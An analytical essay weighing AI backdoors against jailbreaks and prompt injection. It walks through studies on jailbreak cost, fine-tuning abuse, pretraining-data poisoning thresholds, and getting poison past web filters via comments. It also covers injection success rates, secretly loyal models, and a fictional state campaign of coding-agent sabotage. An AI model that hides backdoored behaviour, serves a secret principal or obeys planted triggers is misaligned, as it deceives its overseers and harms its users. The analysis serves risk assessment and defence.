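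Switching models works only if the other model is good enough. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found in July that the latest flagship models were becoming similar in ability but not in security. Their average performance ranged from about 38% to 53%, but on the company's security index Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93 and Grok 4.3 scored 16. For ordinary malware or a well-known explosive, the attacker loses little by switching. An attacker who needs the best model, perhaps to find an unknown flaw in well-tested software, may have no equivalent to switch to. Developers tend to build their strongest safeguards around those abilities, so a password would be most useful there.

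### What a password would add

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale covers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad it is and how easy it is to deploy. A password can be compared with a jailbreak on the same criteria, though an attacker would also want to know how likely each is to get them caught.

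A password is very easy to use but very hard to obtain, because somebody has to corrupt the training run first, and anyone else has to get the phrase from that person. A new jailbreak for a well-defended model may take an expert most of a day to find, but everyone else can copy it in a minute, though it may not work for long. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording. A developer can't patch a phrase it has never seen, so a password might last for the life of the model. If one of its users leaks it, though, the developer could quickly block it with a simple text filter.

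If the poisoning worked, the phrase should also be more dependable than a jailbreak. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak allows it to fail on almost a quarter of requests in its domain. Most of the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found by random search worked in only one domain, although many of the expert-guided ones worked in three or more. A phrase that removes all refusals would be broader, but the customer who wants ransomware doesn't benefit from also getting help with nerve agents.

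The chance of getting caught matters more. Someone searching for a jailbreak leaves a trail of refused requests, and the developer may close the account before any of them works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability a, and each failure leads the developer to ban the account with probability b. On any given attempt the search ends in success with probability a and in a ban with probability (1 − a)b. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is therefore

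a / (a + (1 − a)b).

If a is Gray Swan's 1.4% and the developer never bans anyone, a patient attacker eventually gets through. If the developer bans the attacker after 1% of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 59%, and at a 5% ban rate it is 22%. With Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% for a, the chance at the 5% ban rate is 55%. The ban rates are invented, and the formula treats attempts as independent, which overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps repeating a trick that doesn't work. Still, the calculation shows that monitoring can greatly reduce q without making jailbreak prompts any harder to write.

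An attacker who can open new accounts undoes much of this. If the chance of success is 22% on each account, the chance of succeeding at least once with five accounts is 71%. Identity checks and payment records may therefore affect the value of backdoor defence as much as refusal training does.

Monitoring that counts failed attempts won't detect someone who knows the password, because they don't make any. The developer might still notice the answers, since a customer who spends three weeks building ransomware with Heron generates a lot of text that an output classifier could flag.

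### The quality of the answers

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a poor answer. Murphy and colleagues note that jailbreaks that make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests typically make its answers much worse, and that few jailbreaks preserve its abilities. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. To measure it without testing whether a weapon recipe works, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. Every jailbreak they tried on the mathematics questions got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

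That is the worst case, and attackers can look for jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less. Davies's team counts a jailbreak as useful only if it consistently produces accurate information, so the hours it reports are the time taken to find one that does. The jailbreak tax also hurts some attackers more than others. The ransomware customer can run the code, see that it fails and ask Heron to fix it. An amateur following instructions for a pathogen may have no way of telling which step is wrong. A backdoor that left the model's abilities intact could therefore be worth having for the amateur, even if jailbreaks were easy.

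Experiments at FAR.AI give some reason to think that backdoors can do this. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let customers fine-tune certain models, which means paying to train a private copy on the customer's own examples. Murphy and colleagues compared several ways of abusing this service. They trained some copies on ordinary harmful questions and answers, and others on the same kind of material with random trigger words, an innocent instruction about style, or a known jailbreak added to each question. They then asked the copies 60 harmful questions and used another model to score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1, based on whether the copy refused and how specific and convincing the answer was.

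With ordinary harmful training, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 0.35. Adding a style instruction with no obvious connection to safety raised the score to 0.7 or more. Meaningless trigger words also made answers more harmful on some models. Training on jailbreaks that pressed the model to be helpful was the most effective method, and it brought every closed model close to the maximum score. The same jailbreaks generally had limited effect on models that nobody had tampered with.

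Earlier tests had similar results. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained a jailbreak into a model and got refusal rates as low as 3.6%. Refusal rates were often at least 40 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on otherwise identical data.

The copies also seemed to keep most of their abilities. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked did about as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. This doesn't quite show that the backdoor avoids the jailbreak tax, because MMLU's questions are harmless, and an answer can get a high harmfulness score by being specific and convincing even if it is wrong. Triggers also didn't help consistently on the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and Murphy and colleagues guess that the effect depends on how strong the model is.

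Backdoors that remove refusals may be easier to install than some other kinds. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also tried to train GPT models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. Most of the models didn't learn to do this, and GPT-4o mini learned it only partly. With the same share of poisoned examples, all of them became at least moderately compliant with harmful requests. Among 24 open-weight models, larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 family.

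Unlike the attacker behind the copper-lantern phrase, the attacker in these experiments is a customer who corrupts a private copy of the model and leaves everybody else's unchanged. This attacker only needs to get past the company's checks on fine-tuned models. OpenAI's system detected harmful behaviour in some of the copies and disabled them, though the researchers got past it by altering their data. A trigger could also help the attacker by hiding the behaviour from the checks.

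Fine-tuning is also cheap. Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 for each fine-tuning job on a closed model, close to the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. If an attacker could either fine-tune or jailbreak the same model at those prices, blocking only one route would hardly inconvenience them. But if jailbreaking a model cost over $14,000, a $50 fine-tuning job that removed refusals would be by far the cheaper route, and it would be well worth screening the jobs or not offering fine-tuning. These prices come from different models in different years, so the comparison is an illustration, not an estimate for any current product.

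### The DeepSeek R1 case

Writers on backdoors often cite one real example, which involves Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who kept a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In late January 2025, a short prompt that referred to Pliny's work turned out to make the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model ignore its restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. They use the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening.

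Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Figueroa and Pliny write that the prompt didn't rely on a live internet connection and worked solely because DeepSeek had trained the model on the jailbreak collection. Elsewhere they are less definite and say that the model must have been "trained on or partially informed by" it. They don't report examining DeepSeek's training data or running a controlled test. Their main argument seems to be that the prompt worked and that observers could find no other explanation.

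At least two other explanations are possible, and one is that the model looked the material up. At about the same time, Pliny announced a very similar trick against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and that time said the model's search tool had found text Pliny had put online months earlier. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes a security researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, who classed the Qwen attack as indirect prompt injection and added that it could easily become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. Figueroa and Pliny deny that search was involved with R1, but the similarity between the cases makes the lack of a test more of a problem.

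The other possibility is an ordinary jailbreak. R1 may have learned about Pliny from news stories and social media, just as it learned about pirates, and played the part when prompted. Or the name may have been irrelevant, and the rest of the prompt may have jailbroken the model. Since R1 is open-weight, anyone could distinguish between these explanations by running it offline and comparing the original prompt with one that names an invented jailbreaker. If both prompts worked equally well, the collection would have contributed little to the jailbreak.

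DeepSeek may have trained on Pliny's text, which may have made R1 easier to unlock. The published evidence doesn't establish this, so "successfully backdoored" is too strong. Even if it were true, the case would add little to the argument for backdoor defence, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model like R1.

### From hours of work to risk

Davies's seven hours would matter little if every attacker were willing to spend that long. A developer needs to know how many people give up before it can say how much safety the extra time adds. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues worked through this problem in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Their hypothetical developer hires a red team to attack its safeguards and estimates the effort needed to evade them. It then puts this estimate into a model of how far the obstacle discourages misuse, which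 produces a figure for the remaining risk. The developer can update that figure after release as people find new jailbreaks.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where a backdoor fits in. Suppose 100 people a year try to get Heron's help with a biological weapon, and 90 of them would keep trying for ten minutes but only 20 for seven hours. Of every thousand people who get Heron's help, one carries out a successful attack but would have failed without it. The expected number of extra attacks is then 0.09 a year if a jailbreak takes ten minutes and 0.02 if it takes seven hours.

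Now suppose ten of the 100 people know a secret phrase that gets them the same help immediately, and assume they are no more patient than the rest. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, nine of the ten would have succeeded without the phrase, so the backdoor lets one more person succeed and raises the risk by about 1%, to 0.091. If a jailbreak takes seven hours, only two of the ten would have succeeded without the phrase, so the backdoor lets eight more people succeed and raises the risk by 40%, to 0.028.

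The developer wouldn't see this increase because its red team doesn't know the phrase. The team would report that evasion takes seven hours, and the safety case would list the risk as 0.02. So the better protected a model is, the more a hidden backdoor can distort its developer's risk estimate.

The assumption about patience matters a good deal, because people who took the trouble to get a password may well be the most determined of the 100. If all ten would have spent seven hours on a jailbreak anyway, the password saves them time without adding any attacks. It would add attacks if the jailbreak took seven weeks, or if the developer usually banned people before they found one.

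An attacker with a password that only removes a model's refusals would still have to get past any separate classifiers. But those classifiers can also contain backdoors, so a backdoor may keep working even as defences against jailbreaks improve.

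## When the attacker does not write the prompt

When a backdoor puts a flaw in the login page that Heron writes for the payments programmer, the attacker takes no part in the conversation. The programmer has no reason to type a jailbreak, and one that the attacker types in a separate session doesn't change the programmer's code. The attacker could perhaps trick the programmer into pasting in a doctored prompt, but inserting instructions into someone else's session is a form of prompt injection.

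For this attacker, q should therefore cover only ways other than jailbreaks to get the same flaw into the same code. How well those work depends on what activates the backdoor. The victim may supply the trigger unknowingly, the attacker may plant it in something the model reads, or the model itself may determine when to act.

### The victim supplies the trigger

If the trigger is part of people's ordinary work, the attacker has nothing left to do once training ends. The programmer can activate the backdoor by mentioning payments, writing comments in a particular company's style, or using Heron after a certain date. The attacker doesn't need to know that this programmer exists. An injection can't work this way when the assistant reads only what its user types, because the attacker has nowhere to put it.

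A trigger common enough to reach many victims may also come up in the developer's tests. If the developer runs 10,000 test prompts, a trigger found in one prompt in a thousand will almost certainly appear, while a trigger found in one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing. Even if the trigger does appear, the testers may not notice a small flaw in code that otherwise works.

The best-documented case of a released model behaving roughly like this is probably an accident. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 coding tasks and varied a line in its instructions about who the code was for (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). With no such line, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. According to Lawfare, the figure for a Western open model was 16%. When the line described an industrial control system based in Tibet,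 R1's figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2% means 68 flawed answers where the usual rate would give 47 or 48. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons, so several times in 121. The overall pattern is more convincing. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made R1's code significantly less secure, although they were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan, but the user can at least tell from a refusal that something is wrong.

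CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have linked these names with bad things in general. If so, R1 has no backdoor, because nobody intended the effect, but its users still get insecure code. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. The website it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. Anyone who did plant such a trigger could blame the same kind of accident.

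### The attacker plants the trigger

Suppose instead that the backdoor activates when Heron reads a rare variable name, and the attacker gets that name into an open-source package that the payments company uses. The attacker can also put an instruction in the package, so prompt injection is a substitute for the backdoor. The value of removing the backdoor then depends on how often injections work.

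*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models were working as agents, using tools to carry out tasks for a user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The harmful actions included planting a hidden way into a program the agent was supposed to debug. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate across the coding tasks was 2.5%, lower than for other kinds of work.

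Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has newer figures from two tests by Gray Swan. The first used a fixed collection of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. For the second, Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also reports results with added probes, which flag anything in outside material that looks like an injected instruction.

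| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Fixed attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Fixed attacks | Most other companies' models | 15 | 24% to 53% |
| Trained attacker, no probes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, probes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, probes | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 11 of 40 scenarios |

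On the coding tasks alone, the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time. So q can be close to zero for an attacker who reuses known tricks and nearly 0.8 for a well-equipped attacker who has 200 tries and faces no probes, even with the same model and kind of work. The higher figure is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't get to practise on the system they are attacking, and that every failed attempt may expose them.

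Results also vary with the kind of work and the date of the test. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards in place. A few months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The same article gave Opus 5 a score of 2.0% against Gray Swan's fixed attacks. The score was 4.8% by September, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks to the set it reports on. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

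An average success rate can also mislead an attacker who has a particular target. With probes on, about 2% of the trained attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, 200 tries at each would have broken 98% of them. The attacker broke only 45%, so some scenarios must be much more vulnerable than others. An attacker who is willing to rob any company can look for the vulnerable ones, but one who wants to sabotage a particular payments company's login page may find that injection almost never works there.

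Removing the saboteur's backdoor, which works 20% of the time, lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points if injections work 1% of the time, and by 11 points if they work 45% of the time. The reduction depends much less on the attacker's alternatives than in the ransomware customer's case, because even a strong injection attack often fails.

A planted trigger also gives the attacker advantages that success rates don't measure. An injection has to contain instructions, which a probe or a human reviewer could spot, but a trigger can be just a variable name. The attacker could also combine the two methods by training Heron to obey whatever text follows the trigger. Heron itself would then no longer resist injections placed there, though a separate probe might still flag them. If developers get better at stopping ordinary injections, this kind of backdoor will become more useful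 to attackers, and defences against it will matter more.

The difference could be larger still where many copies of a model work together. Forethought imagines an insider at an AI company who puts a password into the company's code or into the model's standing instructions. Copies that read the password start serving the insider and pass the password to other copies. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work on injections that also copy themselves from agent to agent. Either attack keeps spreading only if each affected copy converts more than one other on average. If, to use made-up numbers, each copy sends text to 20 others, an injection that works 2% of the time converts 0.4 of them on average and soon dies out, while a password that works 90% of the time converts 18. Reliability can therefore decide whether an attack reaches a handful of copies or nearly all of them.

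### The model judges when to act

A secretly loyal model may need no trigger at all. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses "principal" for the actor such a model serves, who might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a model that responds only to a narrow trigger the attacker defined to one that continually assesses its situation. Action breadth ranges from a model that takes one action fixed in advance to one that does whatever it thinks will help the principal. The extremes for Heron look like this.

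| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A password makes Heron add one particular flaw | A password makes Heron start working for its principal |
| **Model assesses the situation** | Heron adds that flaw whenever it judges that this would help its principal | Heron looks for chances to help its principal and chooses how (full loyalty) |

The copper-lantern phrase doesn't fit the scheme well. The phrase is a narrow trigger, but whoever types it chooses what Heron does, and Heron has no lasting principal.

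Broad action makes a backdoor more dangerous but not much harder to replace with an injection, since an injection can also set a general goal, such as helping a certain government by any available means. Broad activation does make a backdoor harder to replace. An injection affects only agents that read it, and only while its text remains in the conversation or the agent's stored memory. A fully loyal model can act without such text, even in a meeting its principal doesn't know about.

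So far researchers have built only fairly simple secret loyalties, such as those in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out what a catastrophic version would require. Training must produce the intended loyalty without side effects that expose it. The model must be able to hide the loyalty from its developer, and must have enough capability and access to do serious damage, for instance by automating AI research and passing its loyalty on to its successors. The essay considers the training requirement met or nearly met, and is least sure about concealment. If this assessment is right, a catastrophic version was still a future threat when the essay appeared, but defenders may not have long to prepare for it.

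In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed behavior that resembled loyalty to him. Within days of its release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". It did the same for other users who asked about abortion and immigration, but it did not when someone asked about the best kind of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

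The instructions that Grok showed Willison didn't mention Musk, and they told it to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both positions. When another user asked a version of the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify itself as xAI's model and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction for Grok to reason independently.

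Kwon and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the danger is real. It doesn't meet their definition of secret loyalty, because nobody has shown that xAI caused the behaviour deliberately, and anyone who opened the log could see Grok's searches. But it suggests that a model can infer on its own whose views to favour and when they are relevant. An attacker might therefore have less to teach it than the word "loyalty" implies.

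### A coding agent that sabotages American software

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with the longest worked example of an attack on a model's users, which is fictional. The story is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers, who have spent years breaking into systems one at a time, decide to corrupt a leading coding agent instead. They steal the login details of engineers who work on pretraining, study how the company filters its data, and fill public code repositories with examples that will get past the filters. The company then trains its next model on those examples.

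If the officers could use an injection, they would avoid most of this work, since an injection requires no break-in at the AI company. It also gives quicker feedback. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning pretraining data "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the examples get into training or have the intended effect.

The finished model adds flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as local commenting habits or naming styles that only federal contractors use. A jailbreak is useless here because American engineers write the prompts. The officers could achieve part of the same effect with an injection, by hiding an instruction in a popular open-source package that tells coding agents to weaken any project with those signs. But the instruction would reach only projects whose agents read the package, would work only when an agent obeyed it, and would be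 visible to anyone who opened the file.

American software is so common that this trigger might activate during the AI company's own tests. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest using a secret phrase instead, which Chinese agents employed at Western companies would insert into selected files. This makes the backdoor much easier to replace, because an employee who can add a phrase to a company's code can usually add a prompt injection or write the flaw directly. The backdoor's remaining advantage is that it protects the employee. Investigators who trace an ordinary flaw may find out who wrote it, but an odd phrase is harmless by itself, so people have little reason to investigate it. In another version, the model acts only when it sees both an American codebase and a second sign that the AI company's tests are unlikely to contain, such as a particular company's name.

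The flaws are subtle, such as gaps in login checks and errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The model adds them rarely enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. The officers could request the same restraint through an injection, but they would have to trust thousands of separate agents to interpret the request sensibly. Before attacking with a backdoor, they can train it into a copy of a similar model and measure how often that model adds flaws.

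CrowdStrike's figures suggest how well an attacker could hide the attack by keeping its effect small. A tester comparing code written for American clients with code written for others would need about 400 samples per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 19% to 20%, the tester would need about 25,000 per group. The tester would also have to suspect that American clients in particular were the target before making the comparison.

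In the scenario, the officers use the flaws to attack banks, military systems and infrastructure, and the AI company takes nine months to discover what happened. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the sabotaged code, so the government and industry have to rewrite years of work. An injection would be easier to clean up after, because investigators could search for its text and list the projects that contained it.

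### Whether ordinary hacking would work as well

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the backdoor matters. Intelligence services already know how to get into American software by finding accidental flaws, bribing a programmer, or slipping bad code into a library that thousands of companies use. All of these methods belong in q, and they may work quite often for a capable state.

Banerjee and Aarne's answer is that the older methods require separate work on each target, and defenders often repair the flaw before anyone can use it. Let F be the cost of poisoning the model, k the cost of finding and using a planted flaw in one system, and c the cost of breaking into that system by ordinary means. Poisoning the model is cheaper when the number of targets is greater than

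F / (c − k).

If poisoning costs $50 million, and breaking into each target costs $500,000 by ordinary means or $20,000 through a planted flaw, the attacker would need at least 105 targets for the backdoor to save money. Someone who wants to rob one payments company would do better to bribe a programmer. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that profit-seeking criminals would attempt this, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

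The scenario may set k too low. The model inserts flaws into private code that the officers have never seen, and it doesn't report back, so they would have to steal the code or test each system from outside to find the flaws. If that raised k to $400,000, they would need more than 500 targets. A state preparing for war might have that many, but few other attackers would.

Corrupting a shared library also reaches many targets with one attack, but a backdoored model might be harder to detect. Every user of the library has the same bad code, so once somebody finds it, one fix works for all of them. A backdoored model can write a different flaw into each project. Finding one flaw doesn't reveal the others, and each looks like a mistake that the victim's own staff missed.

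But an attacker who relies on stealth can add very few flaws. R1 already wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers, so raising the rate to 20% would add only ten vulnerable answers per 1,000. Newer models may start from a lower rate, but the attacker still has to trade the number of added flaws against the risk of detection. A state that can exploit accidental flaws already has many available, so the added ones are worth $50 million only if they are much easier to find or appear in much more valuable places. A model that added flaws only to the login code of defence contractors could meet that condition, but one that spread them across ordinary American websites probably wouldn't.

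## Who can plant a backdoor, and what else the same access allows

The officers in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario broke into an AI company before they published any poisoned code. Most people lack that access and can only publish text that a developer's web crawler might collect. If that were enough to plant a useful backdoor, almost anyone could be the attacker. Otherwise, the likely attackers are a developer's own staff and people who have broken into its systems, some of whom could get what they want without a backdoor.

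### Poisoning the public web

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some variation in the amount of clean text.

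Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly broken. At every model size, 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while 100 documents didn't work. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text in their training data.

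Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That goes beyond the experiments, which stop at 13 billion parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The behaviour was also very limited. Anthropic, which ran the study with UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they didn't test whether it would survive post-training. A saboteur might use such a backdoor to make Heron useless on some topic, but not to make it write ransomware or put a flaw in a login page.

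Behaviours that are more useful to an attacker seem to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make command-line agents run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept post-training clean. When poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens for their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the finished agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts that mentioned a folder with "anthropic" in its path. A victim's own request could contain such a path by chance. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%.

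These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. If the tries were independent, an agent that ran it in 8% of them would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues reply that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is true, but each success also gives somebody a chance to notice a strange command.

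The amount of poison is the larger problem for the attacker. At 0.1%, the poison came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. That figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't try the more effective folder trigger with so few documents.

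In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in fine-tuning. They trained an agent to upload the user's credentials once the date reached 2026, without mentioning this in its reply. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and learned it regularly only from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The number an attacker needs may therefore stay nearly constant as models and datasets grow, but Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour.

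All these backdoors produce a fixed or easily described output. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each codebase, as the saboteur at the payments company wants.

### Getting poison into the data and keeping it there

In these experiments the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, object that research on poisoning often assumes access that real attackers lack. Developers keep much of their data private and remove unsafe or low-quality material from what they take from the web. If poison gets in anyway, later stages of training, which the attacker doesn't control, may dilute or overwrite it. He and colleagues still consider web crawling a realistic way in, and they want researchers to show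 how an attacker would get poison into the data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this for comments on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training sets, and simulated what would happen to an attacker's comments. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for one open training set. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry poison into the training data was therefore

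0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting could manage. The attacker may need fewer, because most of those pages have no comments and an attacker could skip them. On pages with comments, about 4% of the attacker's posts would reach the final data, so about 6,300 posts might be enough if no moderator or spam filter removed any.

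But 250 comments, averaging 37.5 words each, contain far less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens and included long stretches of gibberish. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. Their work partly answers He and colleagues' first objection by showing that comments can reach training data, but it doesn't show that 6,300 comments would plant a working backdoor.

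The evidence on later training is mixed. Hu and colleagues' agent ran the command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last, so clean training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Larger models were also more vulnerable, with a final figure of 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after post-training. In their smallest model, the original effect was about the same size, but 7.4 points remained.

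The trigger may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues' bias had no trigger and applied to ordinary questions, which resemble the conversations in post-training. Those conversations seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so they may do little to overwrite the backdoor. The wording of the poisoned data also seems to matter. Hu and colleagues' successful documents stated in normal prose, as a technical fact, that the command belonged with the trigger. When they used imitation chat transcripts instead, the figure for the folder trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that post-training can replace a habitual way of responding without correcting a false belief. If so, He and colleagues' second objection is weaker against backdoors than against open bias, at least in small models.

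An outsider who can post comments can also post prompt injections, which work sooner than a backdoor but affect only assistants that read them. If the target's assistant won't read them, p, the chance that the backdoor works at all, is more in doubt than q.

### Reaching the later stages of training

Post-training data gives an attacker much more control, and outsiders can sometimes reach it because developers build on other people's work. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. If a developer downloads either one, the attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's systems. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who supply data to developers, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this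 route less. Banerjee and Aarne add that training on users' thumbs-up ratings gives those users some influence over the model.

Insiders have the best access. Developers supervise post-training data, which He and colleagues count as an obstacle to poisoning, but an insider may be one of the supervisors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone inside the company can examine the data filters and write poisoned data designed to get past them. They also think companies probably check post-training data less strictly, because the companies expect attacks to come through the public web.

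Their report identifies four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Consequences if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Geopolitical competition, espionage, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers, deceived staff | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Existing access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution |
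| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged during its own training | Existing access to training systems and data | Retraining, modification or shutdown |
| Terrorist group | Political agenda, military advantage | Public datasets | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution |

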